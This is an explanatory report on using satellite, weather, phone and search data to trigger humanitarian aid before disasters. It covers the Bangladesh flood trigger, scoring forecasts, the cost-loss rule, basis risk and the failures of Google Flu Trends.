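# Predicting humanitarian crises with digital data: nowcasts, early aid and the cost of forecast errors

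## How digital data came to be used to send aid before a disaster

Humanitarian aid is the food, cash, shelter, water and medical care that governments, United Nations agencies, Red Cross and Red Crescent societies and charities give to people in disasters, wars and famines. Nearly all of it arrives after the harm is done. Over the past decade or so, a small part has begun to go out earlier, when a forecast crosses a threshold that agencies and donors set in advance. Agencies call this anticipatory action. The forecasts come from satellite images, weather and river models, phone records and other digital data.

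People acted on signs of coming disasters long before computers. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) mentions herders in Kenya's drylands who use animal behaviour, flowering plants and cloud patterns to predict droughts and floods, and it traces formal early warning systems back to the 1970s. Those systems mostly lacked funding tied to their warnings.

### Where the time goes

Aid usually follows a disaster, an assessment and an appeal, in that order. Assessment teams have to reach a place that may be flooded or under attack, and interview enough households to estimate how many people need each kind of help. Agencies turn the findings into a costed plan. Donor governments consider the plan and transfer money, often over months. Agencies buy goods, draw up lists of recipients and start paying them only once the money arrives. The response to drought is even slower, because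 surveys tend to detect hunger only after the harvest has failed. Many appeals are never fully funded. Those coordinated by the UN raised 16.6 billion dollars in 2025, or 35 per cent of the amount requested, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026).

Aid can therefore be delayed by a wait for information and by a wait for decisions, and digital data can shorten the first. A nowcast is an estimate of present conditions made before official or survey figures are available. For example, it might estimate how many people in a district are short of food this week when the last survey is five months old. A forecast is a statement about future conditions, and a useful one includes a probability and a date. Neither obliges anyone to fund aid. Forecasters had been warning of famine in Somalia for 11 months before the UN declared it in July 2011, but most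 of the aid came only after the declaration.

Anticipatory action tries to cut the wait for decisions as well, by making them before the season starts. *Anticipatory Action in 2024*, an annual survey by the Anticipation Hub, a platform hosted by the German Red Cross, defines it as acting ahead of a predicted hazard to prevent or reduce its impacts before they fully unfold, preferably with the activities, thresholds and money agreed beforehand. A plan agreed in this way is called a "framework". Its trigger is the threshold that releases the money, and an activation happens when conditions meet the trigger and agencies carry out the plan. Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues (2026) write in *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* that humanitarian agencies developed the approach because warnings alone did not reliably lead to timely action.

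### One plan, from river model to household

The Jamuna, the Bangladeshi stretch of the Brahmaputra, floods badly every few years. The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society developed the first trigger thresholds for these floods in 2015, according to the *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian work. In 2020 OCHA built on that work with a joint plan for several agencies, using money from the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), the UN's pool of donor money for emergencies.

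The plan uses forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System, or GloFAS. GloFAS takes 51 versions of the same weather forecast, each with slightly different starting conditions, and runs each through a model of how rain turns into river flow. The share of runs in which the river passes a given level serves as the probability. Under the original plan, the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh*, agencies get ready when the forecast gives, ten days ahead, a more than 50 per cent chance that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauging station will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over a three-day period. The Jamuna reaches that flow about once in five years. The plan uses GloFAS partly because, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, it was the only openly available model that looked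 ten days ahead and could predict three consecutive days above the threshold.

A readiness alert frees staff time and starts preparations, but the main payment waits for a second, shorter-range forecast from Bangladesh's own Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre. That forecast looks five days ahead and gives a single expected water level with no probability. The Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh* (2021), a summary of the Red Crescent's flood protocol, reports that 60 per cent of readiness alerts issued 15 days ahead by a newer version of GloFAS later met the activation trigger for payment. In the 2020 flood, the readiness stage gave eight days of lead time instead of the ten that planners expected.

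On 4 July 2024 the river forecasts met the trigger. CERF allocated 6.2 million dollars within 16 minutes, and partners added 2.3 million, according to South Asia Times' *Early Warning*. CERF could act this quickly because the agencies had already agreed who would do what and at what price. They had also registered 500,000 households and arranged to pay through bKash, a mobile-money service, according to Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025). Each household they chose received 5,000 taka, about 43 dollars.

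The number of people this reached varies by source. The Financial Protection Forum gives 478,140, the Anticipation Hub gives 447,800 for the cash transfers, and South Asia Times gives about 430,000. Counts of people who received warnings vary more, from 1.5 million to over 2 million. None of the sources reconciles these differences, which probably come from counting different partners or different kinds of help. At four or five people per household, the cash went to roughly 100,000 households, a fifth of those on the register.

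The timing is also looser than the word "before" implies. The activation came four days ahead of the flood, according to a factsheet from WFP, the UN's World Food Programme, while South Asia Times reported that the aid arrived within five days of the warning and ahead of the peak. Some families may well have received their money when the water was already rising. That still meets the definition, which only requires action before the worst effects. An April 2026 activation for flash floods in north-eastern Bangladesh stretches the definition further. According to WFP, observed water levels met the trigger when crop fields were already under water. OCHA has deliberately included a similar option in its cyclone plans for Haiti and Mozambique, so that observed wind or rain at landfall can release the money if a storm strengthens too late for the forecast to catch it. This is a sensible backstop,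 but it pays for fast response, so a total that mixes such cases with ten-day forecasts doesn't measure only aid sent in advance.

### What the data measure

River flow is a fairly easy case because forecasters can check the model against a river gauge every day. Most of the other data in use are less directly related to what agencies care about.

| Data | What it captures directly | What agencies use it to stand for | How the link can fail |
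|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite images | Sunlight reflected from the ground | Healthy crops and pasture, and so the harvest | Cloud hides the ground; weeds are green too |
| Radar satellite images | The echo of a radio pulse | Standing water | Trees and buildings mask floods; the satellite may pass after the peak |
| Rainfall estimates | Cloud temperature and microwave signals, plus some rain gauges | Rain on a particular district | Poor countries have few gauges to correct the estimate |
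| River models | Nothing directly; they calculate flow from weather data | Water at people's doors | Dams, embankments and local terrain |
| Phone records | Which mast carried a call, and when | Where people are and whether they have fled; sometimes poverty | The poorest own fewer phones; masts fail in disasters |
| Online activity | Searches, posts and clicks | Worry, illness or plans to move | News coverage drives searches as well |
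| Market prices | What traders charge in the markets surveyed | Whether households can afford food | Incomes change too; closed markets report nothing |
| Conflict reports | Events that journalists and observers recorded | Violence and danger | Reporters cannot reach some of the worst places |

A hunger forecast may need several of these steps in a row. It might use the greenness of vegetation to estimate the harvest, the harvest to estimate how much food households have, and that to estimate how many people will need help. Each step adds error. Machine learning estimates these links from past examples, so analysts don't have to specify them by hand. It can find combinations that an analyst would miss, but it can't recover information that the data never contained.

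Some systems therefore add reports from people on the ground. In the Akobo area of South Sudan, the Danish Refugee Council combines a machine-learning model of displacement with warning signs that local peace committees report. Farmers and field staff report locusts through a smartphone app from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and national centres merge the sightings with weather data. Local measurements are often scarce. OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data, which tests forecasts and designs triggers for OCHA's plans, notes that half of the first 30 countries in the UN's early-warning initiative have only basic capacity for monitoring and forecasting.

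### The scale for hunger

For floods the outcome is water. For hunger agencies need an agreed scale, and most of them use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC. It has five phases:

| Phase | Name | Roughly what it means for a household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | It can meet its food and other basic needs |
| 2 | Stressed | It has just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials |
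| 3 | Crisis | It has gaps in its food, or fills them by selling things it needs to earn a living |
| 4 | Emergency | It has large food gaps, or survives only by extreme measures |
| 5 | Catastrophe or famine | It has almost no food, even after trying everything |

An area is assigned the most severe phase that at least a fifth of its people have reached or passed. Famine, which applies only to areas, has a stricter test: at least a fifth of households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people per 10,000 die each day from hunger or from its interaction with disease. Phase 3 is the usual threshold for urgent aid, which is why so many forecasts target "phase 3 or worse".

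National working groups of government staff, UN agencies and charities assign most of the phases, reviewing the evidence and agreeing on a classification by consensus. A separate committee of independent experts reviews any finding of famine. West Africa and the Sahel use a regional equivalent, the Cadre Harmonisé, with a closely matched scale. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government set up in 1985, publishes its own analyses using IPC-compatible phases.

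An IPC phase is a committee's judgement based on rainfall, prices, conflict and usually surveys, though the surveys are not always recent. A model that predicts the phase from rainfall, prices and conflict is therefore partly predicting what analysts conclude from those same figures, which is somewhat different from predicting hunger.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once there is an agreed outcome, anyone can score a forecast by counting. Suppose a system covers ten districts for ten years, making 100 flood seasons, and a severe flood occurs in ten of them.

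| | Flood came | No flood came |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 6 hits | 6 false alarms |
| **No alarm** | 4 misses | 84 correct silences |

Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by an event, here 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent. Recall is the share of events that were preceded by an alarm, here 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. Overall accuracy is close to useless for rare events. The system was right in 90 seasons out of 100, but a system that never raised an alarm would have been right just as often.

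The base rate is how often the event happens in the place and period considered, here 10 per cent. It has a large effect on precision. If the same system were used in drier districts, where floods come in only 2 per cent of seasons, it might still catch 60 per cent of floods and raise false alarms in the same share of seasons without floods. Over 1,000 seasons it would then produce 12 hits and about 65 false alarms, and precision would fall from 50 per cent to about 16 per cent.

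Forecasts are well calibrated if events occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, floods should follow about 70 per cent of the forecasts that gave them a 70 per cent chance. A well-calibrated forecast can still be of little use, such as one that gives the average frequency of floods as the probability every year.

Real forecasts can be hard to sort into these four boxes. The 60 per cent "success rate" of the Bangladeshi readiness alerts is a kind of precision, but an alert counts as a success when a second forecast crosses its own threshold, whether or not a flood follows. In South Sudan, the displacement system predicted in May 2024 that 1,500 people would have to flee within three months. The Danish Refugee Council then arranged peace talks between the Lou Nuer and Murle groups, and tensions eased. The Anticipation Hub credits the talks, based on a comparison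 with neighbouring counties. If that is right, a simple count would wrongly class a good forecast as a false alarm. Preparing for a disaster also costs money when none comes. According to Labeille and Kirby, the International Rescue Committee spent six months and roughly 112,000 dollars in Turkana, Kenya, on a plan that covered 1,300 households, but the drought or flood it was meant for never came. Whether such spending is worthwhile depends on a rule for when to act, and setting that rule takes more information than the four boxes contain.

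### How much money is involved

In 2025, agencies activated anticipatory action plans 146 times in 54 countries, released almost $120 million and reached 9.6 million people, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). The Hub's annual counts are below.

| Year | Activations | Money released (million dollars) | Active plans |
|---|---|---|---|
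| 2022 | 47 | 53.8 | 70 |
| 2023 | 98 | 198 | 107 |
| 2024 | 121 | 110.7 | 154 |
| 2025 | 146 | almost 120 | 262 |

The number of plans grew again in 2025, which the Hub presents as another year of growth, but funding has not kept up. The average activation released about 2 million dollars in 2023 and about 0.8 million in 2025, and the number of people reached fell from over 17 million in 2024 to 9.6 million in 2025. The implementing organisations reported these figures themselves, and part of the jump in 2023 reflects wider data collection. The figures measure activity and don't show whether the people reached were better off for getting help early.

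Estimates of the anticipatory share of humanitarian funding range from under half a per cent to about 1 per cent, mainly because some count money set aside and others count money paid out. Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* found 305 million dollars available in plans in 2023, or 0.7 per cent of international humanitarian aid. Only 198 million of it was paid out, which is about 0.45 per cent of the same total. Such a gap is normal, since a plan for a one-in-five-year flood should go unused in most years. ALNAP, a network that studies humanitarian performance, put all humanitarian funding at 33 billion dollars in 2025, down from 47 billion in 2023, in a presentation recorded in UN Transcripts' *Evidence in an Era of Change* (2026). The 120 million released is just under 0.4 per cent of the 2025 total, which fits the "less than half a percent" that Labeille and Kirby give.

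Other figures near 1 per cent measure something broader. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Just 1.1% of total crisis financing from international development donors was arranged* (2024) gives the share of development donors' crisis financing in 2022 that they had arranged in advance. Pre-arranged finance includes insurance and standby loans as well as anticipatory action, and much of it pays out after a disaster. Tracking is also poor, because agencies often fund early action from unlabelled internal budgets and do not always separate "fuel" money, which pays for the aid itself, from "build" money, which pays for forecasts, registers and planning.

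By any of these counts, the share is far smaller than what could be spent ahead of predictable hazards. Development Initiatives cites earlier research which found that about a fifth of humanitarian responses between 2014 and 2017 were to foreseeable crises. In December 2024 the Grand Bargain, a forum of major donors and aid agencies, encouraged donors to spend at least 5 per cent of their humanitarian funding on anticipatory action (Anticipation Hub, *Grand Bargain caucus on anticipatory action closes with commitments*). Most have not done so. On 2025 funding, 5 per cent would be about 1.65 billion dollars, though that would include build money. Germany had set the same target earlier and reached it in 2023. Gaus, Steets and Kröner (2026), in *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises*, found that budget cuts had since in effect halved the sum that Germany's 5 per cent yields, and recommended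 raising the target to 10 per cent.

The supply of fuel money also depends heavily on CERF, which provided about half of the world's pre-arranged funding for anticipatory action in 2024 and by mid-November 2025 had committed 124.7 million dollars to 25 plans in 20 countries, according to CERF (2025). The UN is now trying to bring in private insurers. On 12 November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, six UN agencies launched the Disaster Risk Financing Platform, which aims to secure access to more than 3 billion dollars by 2030 and to protect 75 million people, according to FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026). The platform's first results are insurance policies that back the anticipatory programmes of OCHA and UNICEF.

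## When an uncertain forecast justifies spending money

Suppose 50 dollars of aid, sent to a household before a flood, prevents 200 dollars of losses, perhaps because the family can move its seed and animals to dry ground. The agency spends the 50 dollars whether or not the flood comes, but the aid prevents losses only if it does. If the probability of a flood is *p*, the aid prevents 200 × *p* dollars of losses on average. This exceeds the 50-dollar cost when *p* is above 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25.

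Forecasters call the general form the cost-loss rule. Acting is justified when the probability of the event is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting avoids. A 30 per cent chance of flooding is therefore enough to justify this aid. An evacuation that costs 700 dollars a family and avoids 1,000 dollars in losses is justified only if the chance of flooding is above 70 per cent.

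The division is easy, but deciding what to count as cost and as avoided loss is not. Small changes in the example move the threshold a long way:

| What changes | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 ÷ 200 | 0.25 |
| Each false alarm costs a further 50 dollars, for instance to take goods back to a warehouse | (50 + 50) ÷ (200 + 50) | 0.40 |
| The flood would reach only half of the households that get aid | 50 ÷ 100 | 0.50 |
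| Aid sent after the flood would cost the same and still prevent 120 dollars of the loss | 50 ÷ (200 − 120 + 50) | 0.38 |

The third row arises because agencies have to choose recipients before they know which places will flood. *Anticipatory action* (2022), by OCHA staff, treats this as a trade-off, since early aid gives households more options while later aid can go to the people the disaster hit. The fourth row matters because most agencies would send something after a flood anyway, so comparing early action with no aid makes it look better than it is. The better measure is how much more the same money does when it arrives early, which randomised trials of early cash try to measure.

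An agency also pays some costs every year, whatever the forecast. Humphrey and Kurtz write in *Beyond 'Does it work?'* that donors now ask how often a plan must activate to break even once they count forecasting, readiness and coordination. If each activation gains 30 dollars per household and the plan costs 5 dollars per household each year to maintain, it has to activate at least once every six years. By this measure, a plan that never activates, like the one in Turkana, loses all the money spent on it.

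### When the stated probability is wrong

Suppose a forecast gives a 40 per cent chance of a flood and the agency pays 10,000 households. It spends 500,000 dollars and expects to prevent 800,000 dollars of losses on average. If floods follow only 15 per cent of such forecasts, the aid prevents an average of only 300,000 dollars of losses. The agency would then do better to ignore the forecast, because acting on it loses an average of 200,000 dollars each time.

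An overconfident forecast doesn't always lead to a bad decision. If floods followed 30 per cent of these forecasts, the agency would gain less than it expected but would still be right to pay. The error costs money only when the stated probability and the true one are on opposite sides of the threshold. The agency therefore needs to know how often floods follow the forecasts that would release its money, not just the average score across all forecasts.

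It may take decades to learn from experience whether a forecast is right as often as promised. A plan that activates once in five years takes about 25 years to reach five activations, and even five are too few to tell a good forecast from a poor one reliably. If a forecast is promised to be right 40 per cent of the time but its true rate is 15 per cent, there is still about a one in six chance that it will be right at least twice in five activations and appear to meet the promise. There is also a one in three chance that a forecast with a true rate of 40 per cent will be right once or never.

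MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021), in *Playing the long game*, simulated this problem for seasonal forecasts, where an agency makes only one decision a year. In their main example, 200 dollars of early action prevents a 1,000-dollar loss from an event that happens one year in five. Without a forecast, an agency can either act every year or never act, and both policies cost an average of 200 dollars a year. Acting on a forecast that catches 80 per cent of events, with 40 per cent of its alarms false, cuts the average to about 93 dollars, and a perfect forecast would cut it to 40 dollars.

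That is a large saving, yet in about a quarter of the simulated runs, acting on the forecast had cost more by the end of the first year than never acting. It took around 20 years to be 95 per cent confident that the forecast had saved money. With a weaker forecast, which predicted 40 per cent of events and 60 per cent of whose alarms were false, it took at least 50 years. MacLeod and colleagues found skill roughly this low in real forecasts of very wet March-to-May seasons in Kenya. They warn that a run of early errors could lead donors to cancel a programme that would have saved money in the long run. A bad forecast with a lucky start can also stay in use for years.

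If enough past forecasts exist, researchers can use them to find out sooner whether following a model saves money. They run the model over old weather and calculate what a user would have spent by following it. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a six-hour rainfall forecast, uses a common score based on this calculation. A perfect forecast scores 1, the best policy based only on long-run averages scores 0, and a negative score means that a user would have saved money by ignoring the forecast.

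### Rare floods and false alarms

Suppose that floods occur in 2 per cent of weeks, and that a model predicts 90 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of weeks without a flood. Over 1,000 weeks, the model would predict 18 of the 20 floods and raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 weeks. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, would be correct.

If aid costs 50 dollars and prevents a loss of 200 when a flood follows, the forecast is barely accurate enough to justify the spending. The 67 payments cost 3,350 dollars per household and prevent 3,600 dollars of losses, a gain of 250 dollars over 19 years. If floods came in 1 per cent of weeks, precision would fall to about 15 per cent and acting on the same model's forecasts would lose money.

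Catching more floods does surprisingly little to raise a model's precision, the share of its alarms that are followed by a flood. Even if the model caught every flood, its precision would be only 29 per cent. If it caught 90 per cent of floods but gave false alarms in 2 per cent of quiet weeks instead of 5 per cent, its precision would be 48 per cent. A donor who knows only that a model "catches 90 per cent of floods" therefore can't tell whether to pay for aid when it raises an alarm.

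Rare floods usually do more damage, which lowers the probability threshold for acting, but only if the aid can prevent that damage. *A framework for comparing permanent and forecast-based flood risk-reduction strategies* found that action against frequent, low-impact floods could be more cost-effective than action against rare, high-impact ones. This is awkward for aid agencies, which mostly plan for unusual disasters that people cannot cope with alone.

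### From a rule to a fund

The cost-loss rule is decades old but long had little effect on humanitarian spending. In *Forecast-based financing*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to build the rule into aid budgets. They argued that agencies ignored warnings because they had no money to act on them and nobody had the job of deciding whether to act. Staff who acted on a forecast also risked being blamed if nothing happened.

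One proposal for acting on uncertain forecasts has three parts. First, an agency lists the actions it could take, drops those it couldn't finish in the time available, and matches the rest to forecast probabilities. For example, a community can clear its drains on a seasonal forecast, while a flood drill takes hours or days and does little harm if no flood comes. Second, a dedicated fund pays for the matched actions whenever the forecast reaches the agreed level. Third, written procedures name the person who must act every time this happens.

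To decide whether a trigger is worth having, the proposal compares the losses that its hits prevent with the cost of all its alarms:

avoided loss × hits > cost × (hits + false alarms) + extra cost of acting in vain × false alarms

Missed crises don't affect the comparison, because households suffer those losses with or without the system. If a false alarm costs no more than the action itself, dividing both sides by the number of alarms gives the cost-loss rule again, with the trigger's precision in place of a single probability.

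Passing this test means only that using a trigger is better than never acting. Suppose a trigger produces ten alarms with a 60 per cent chance of flooding and ten with a 15 per cent chance. Its precision is 37.5 per cent, above the 25 per cent needed to pass. But the ten weaker alarms cost 500 dollars a household and prevent an average of 300 dollars in losses, so the agency should raise the trigger threshold to exclude them. *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, a follow-up by Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, addresses the separate step of choosing the best threshold.

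According to MacLeod and colleagues, humanitarian organisations have rarely applied the full method, partly because they lack good estimates of losses and of forecast skill. Rules of thumb are easier to apply. For example, researchers on a project in two Ugandan districts looked for triggers at which fewer than half of the alarms would be false. The 2015 proposal uses rainfall alerts in England and Wales as its worked example. Emergency responders there would do no more than raise awareness unless at least 70 per cent of alerts were right. In the areas studied, flooding followed only 9 of the 36 lowest-level alerts.

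Any such standard implies a view about how the losses aid prevents compare with its cost. A 50 per cent standard makes sense for aid that prevents losses worth twice its cost, and a 70 per cent standard for aid that prevents losses worth about 1.4 times its cost. If aid prevents losses worth four times its cost, both standards are too high, and people would go without help that was worth sending.

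### A budget that can pay only once

Unlike the agency described so far, most funds can't pay at every alarm. The first pilots of the 2015 proposal had 100,000 euros for Uganda and 50,000 for Togo, and those sums limited what the Red Cross societies could do in a year.

Suppose the same model triggers a fund that can pay only once in each 20-week flood season. Over 100 seasons there will be about 40 floods, and the model will catch 36 of them. The fund will pay in about 75 seasons, the number with at least one alarm, but about 55 of those first alarms will be false. Only 20 floods will get early aid, half the total, even though the model catches 90 per cent. The other 16 floods it catches will come after the fund has spent its money for the season, usually on a false alarm.

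An agency with one payment should therefore require a higher *p* early in the season, high enough to cover the value of saving the money as well as the 50 dollars. If there is an even chance of a later alarm that would gain 40 dollars a household, waiting is worth 20 dollars and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.35. By the last week, no later alarm is possible and the threshold returns to 0.25. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), which models officials who can override a standard decision only a limited number of times, derives the same rule. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues also suggested stricter thresholds at the start of a budget period and looser ones near its end.

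A changing threshold is harder to explain to a district official or an insurer, though, and pooling money may be simpler. CERF pays for early action from the same pot it uses for ordinary emergencies, so the money doesn't sit idle in years without a trigger, and one false alarm in Niger need not leave Niger uncovered. But a false alarm still uses up money that would have gone to the next emergency. De Clercq, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose optimisation methods that would weigh such competing needs directly, on the grounds that fixed thresholds may leave them out.

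### Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

Forecasts usually improve as the event gets closer, but less time remains to act on them. Suppose that ten days ahead the chance of a flood is 35 per cent, and 50 dollars of aid sent then would prevent 200 dollars of losses. Sending it gains 20 dollars on average. By three days ahead, the forecast will have moved to either 70 per cent or zero, with equal likelihood. An agency that waits will send aid only if the chance rises to 70 per cent. If the same aid sent at three days prevents 150 dollars of losses, waiting is better, with an average gain of 27.50 dollars. If it prevents only 100 dollars, waiting gains 10 dollars on average, and the agency should act at ten days despite the weaker forecast.

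In a case study of flood warnings, Verkade and Werner (2011) also found that more lead time did not always reduce losses further, and that the best lead time depended on the forecast's uncertainty and the user's cost-loss ratio.

In *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods*, Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues (2019) added limits on labour and money. They used nearly eight years of GloFAS forecasts for a stretch of the Victoria Nile in Uganda to model a crew building a ring of sandbags around a fictitious area. With more days of warning, the crew can protect more land. The best time to start was four or five days ahead for small floods and seven for medium floods. If the crew could have placed unlimited sandbags in a day, the best time would have been one day ahead. For big floods, acting on the forecasts had little or no value at any lead time,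 because the budget could protect at most 30 per cent of the area.

Acting in two stages helped. If the agency trained volunteers in response to a 14-day forecast, sandbagging later was cheaper and quicker, and for medium floods the crew could wait one more day for a better forecast. The readiness stage in Bangladesh is based on the same reasoning.

The exact numbers of days shouldn't guide anyone's plan, because the study counted all periods when flow was in its top 20, 15 or 10 per cent as "floods" to get enough cases, and checked GloFAS forecasts against GloFAS's own estimate of current flow rather than gauge readings. An agency that set the trigger probability at 90 per cent to be nearly certain of a flood would not have achieved that. Raising the trigger from 30 to 90 per cent changed the hits and false alarms very little, partly because the model tended to give high probabilities on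 this river.

For some hazards, an agency needs more time to act than a sufficiently certain forecast can give. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, call this an "anticipation gap". Tropical cyclones often leave two or three days, which was usually too little time until agencies learned to move faster. An agency can also wait for forecasting to improve or act on less certain forecasts, though the latter makes most sense for cheap steps such as checking who is on duty. Thompson and Gibbins also suggest rules for stopping a plan when the forecast changes. That is hard under the 2015 proposal, which commits an agency to act whenever the threshold is met.

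### Basis risk

An agency that pays on a trigger always accepts basis risk, which is the risk that the trigger releases money when people are not harmed or fails to release it when they are. Either error can occur because the forecast is wrong, or because it correctly predicts an event that doesn't match the harm. For example, a river may reach the trigger level while the embankments hold, or heavy local rain may flood a town while the river stays low. Malawi's drought insurance failed to pay in 2016 partly because its model used the wrong information about crops.

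Thompson and Gibbins divide basis risk in another way, by cause. Their Type I is bad luck on a single occasion, when the probability was right but the less likely outcome happened. Type II is an error in the probabilities themselves, which shows up only over many forecasts. Either type can lead to either kind of mistake, as these cases show for a trigger set at 25 per cent:

| | Money goes out, no flood comes | A flood comes, no money goes out |
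|---|---|---|
| **Type I: bad luck** | The forecast gave 70 per cent, correctly, and this was one of the three times in ten without a flood | The forecast gave 10 per cent, correctly, and this was the one time in ten |
| **Type II: wrong probabilities** | Floods follow only 15 per cent of the forecasts that give 40 per cent | Floods follow 40 per cent of the forecasts that give 15 per cent |

The distinction matters because bad luck and wrong probabilities harm different people. An insurer or a large fund can spread bad luck over many countries and years until it averages out. Wrong probabilities are a bigger danger to it because they could empty the fund, so it uses short contracts that it can reprice. A village can't spread its risk this way, and if a flood comes and the money doesn't, a correct payment in another country is no help. MacLeod and colleagues point to a related limit of the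 cost-loss rule, which is that donors pay the cost while other people suffer the loss.

Thompson and Gibbins object to the term "false alarm", because a system that acts on probabilities will sometimes act in vain even when it works perfectly. They are right, but someone could defend a system that doesn't work in the same way. A single wasted payment could be due to bad luck or a bad model, and only a record of many forecasts can show which. In a survey of 28 practitioners and interviews with six more, Thompson and Gibbins found that agencies often don't have such a record. Several people told them that nobody routinely tested forecasts against the outcome that mattered for the decision, and that agencies chose forecasts by availability and reputation. The sample was not representative, so it can't show how common this is.

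One interviewee had adjusted trigger levels until the scheme paid out about as often as planned, instead of trusting the model's return periods. This keeps the budget under control but doesn't ensure that the payments come in the right years.

Better models don't automatically solve this, because a trigger also has to be simple enough for governments and communities to accept. One interviewee knowingly chose a scheme with more basis risk because the countries involved did not understand the more accurate method. A committee, such as the one that runs the Start Fund for a network of charities, can decide to release money for an expected disease outbreak or movement of refugees for which no tested model exists. Reinsurers, however, want a numerical trigger they can write into a contract.

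When a payout has a numerical trigger, it can depend heavily on one measurement. Mexico received no payout from a catastrophe bond after Hurricane Odile in 2014 and a reduced one after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. In both cases, an amateur storm chaser's readings significantly influenced the official estimate of the storm's pressure. Thompson and Gibbins recommend payments that rise gradually with severity where schemes can manage the complexity. This would make each reading less decisive.

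### "No regrets"

Supporters of early aid reply that it does some good even if no disaster comes, because the people who receive it are usually very poor. *Anticipatory action* makes this case for OCHA's plans and calls it a "no regrets" approach. PreventionWeb's explainer, also titled *Anticipatory action*, uses the phrase more loosely for a willingness to accept some uncertainty in order to act early. Of these two meanings, only the claim that aid helps even without a disaster can be tested.

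Suppose 50 dollars of aid does 200 dollars of good if a flood comes and 30 dollars of good if it doesn't. The threshold then falls from 0.25 to about 0.12. Acting on the overconfident forecast with a true rate of 15 per cent no longer wastes money, because the aid does 55.50 dollars of good on average. If the aid did 50 dollars of good even without a flood, the agency could send it without any forecast, as an ordinary anti-poverty programme. The agency would then need some other reason to tie the aid to a river model.

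Some early aid is useful even if the disaster doesn't happen. A family can spend cash on food or school fees in any year. Other measures can leave people worse off. In southern Africa, farmers planted less land because forecasters expected the 1998 El Niño to bring drought, but the drought didn't come. In 1995 the Netherlands evacuated about 200,000 people in case dykes failed, but the dykes held.

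Giving people cash early can be a mistake, even if it helps them, when others need it more. The UN's plan for 2027 aims to reach 148 million of the 234 million people who need emergency aid, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). The UN refugee agency had raised only 2.9 billion dollars of the 8.5 billion it sought for 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026). If the same 50 dollars would do 90 dollars of good for a family that is already going hungry, an aid agency should compare the benefit of early aid with 90 dollars, not 50. This raises the threshold probability of flooding to about 0.35, so a true 40 per cent chance still justifies early aid. At a true rate of 15 per cent, aid to 10,000 households does 555,000 dollars of good but gives up 900,000 dollars of good elsewhere. *CERES* (2026),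 which describes an early-warning system for hunger, acknowledges that a wrong top-level alert could draw resources away from genuine crises.

The "no regrets" argument is strongest when the recipients would have been near the top of the list for aid anyway, or when the donor would not have released the money for anything more urgent, but it is weakest when a fund can pay only once. If a flood comes six weeks after a false alarm, the families may already have spent the cash on food and debts, and the fund will have nothing left to send them.

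## Digital estimates of the present compared with surveys and official counts

A nowcast is easier to check than a forecast of a rare flood, because the survey or official count it estimates usually arrives later. To be useful, the nowcast has to be closer to that later figure than the last available survey or count was. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels in the United States from web searches, could be checked this way every week for years. It wasn't built for aid agencies, but some of the nowcasts they use could go wrong in the same way.

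### Flu levels from web searches

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, usually about two weeks late. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate that share for the current week. Its engineers compared the popularity over time of each of 50 million common search queries with the CDC's past figures, and combined the 45 that matched best. Early reports put the model's accuracy at 97 per cent, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance.

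Google Flu Trends selected its search queries from 50 million candidates by matching them to only 1,152 CDC figures, so some good matches were bound to be accidental. If one unrelated query in a million followed the flu season by chance, there would be 50 of them, more than the model used. The engineers removed some obvious accidental matches, such as searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) nevertheless calls the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". That version missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which began outside the normal flu season.

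Google rebuilt its Flu Trends model in September 2009, using data from the start of that year's flu pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared both versions with CDC figures for March to December 2009. This was a fair test of the old version, but the new one had been fitted to data from some of the same weeks.

The rebuilt model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011, and in the 2012–13 season its estimates reached more than double the CDC figure. Lazer and colleagues put more weight on changes to the search engine than on the common explanation that news coverage made healthy people search for flu. They doubt that news coverage was the main reason because the errors lasted two years and the model had handled earlier media scares. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional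 search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Either change could increase flu searches even if flu itself did not increase. The evidence is circumstantial, since Google never published the 45 queries and outsiders couldn't rerun the model.

Projecting forward from the CDC's two-week-old figures, with an allowance for the season, gave an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two cut the error to 0.23, so Flu Trends added useful information even while its own estimates were poor. Much of its error was also easy to predict, because overestimates usually came in consecutive weeks. Regular correction against the latest CDC data would have removed a good part of it.

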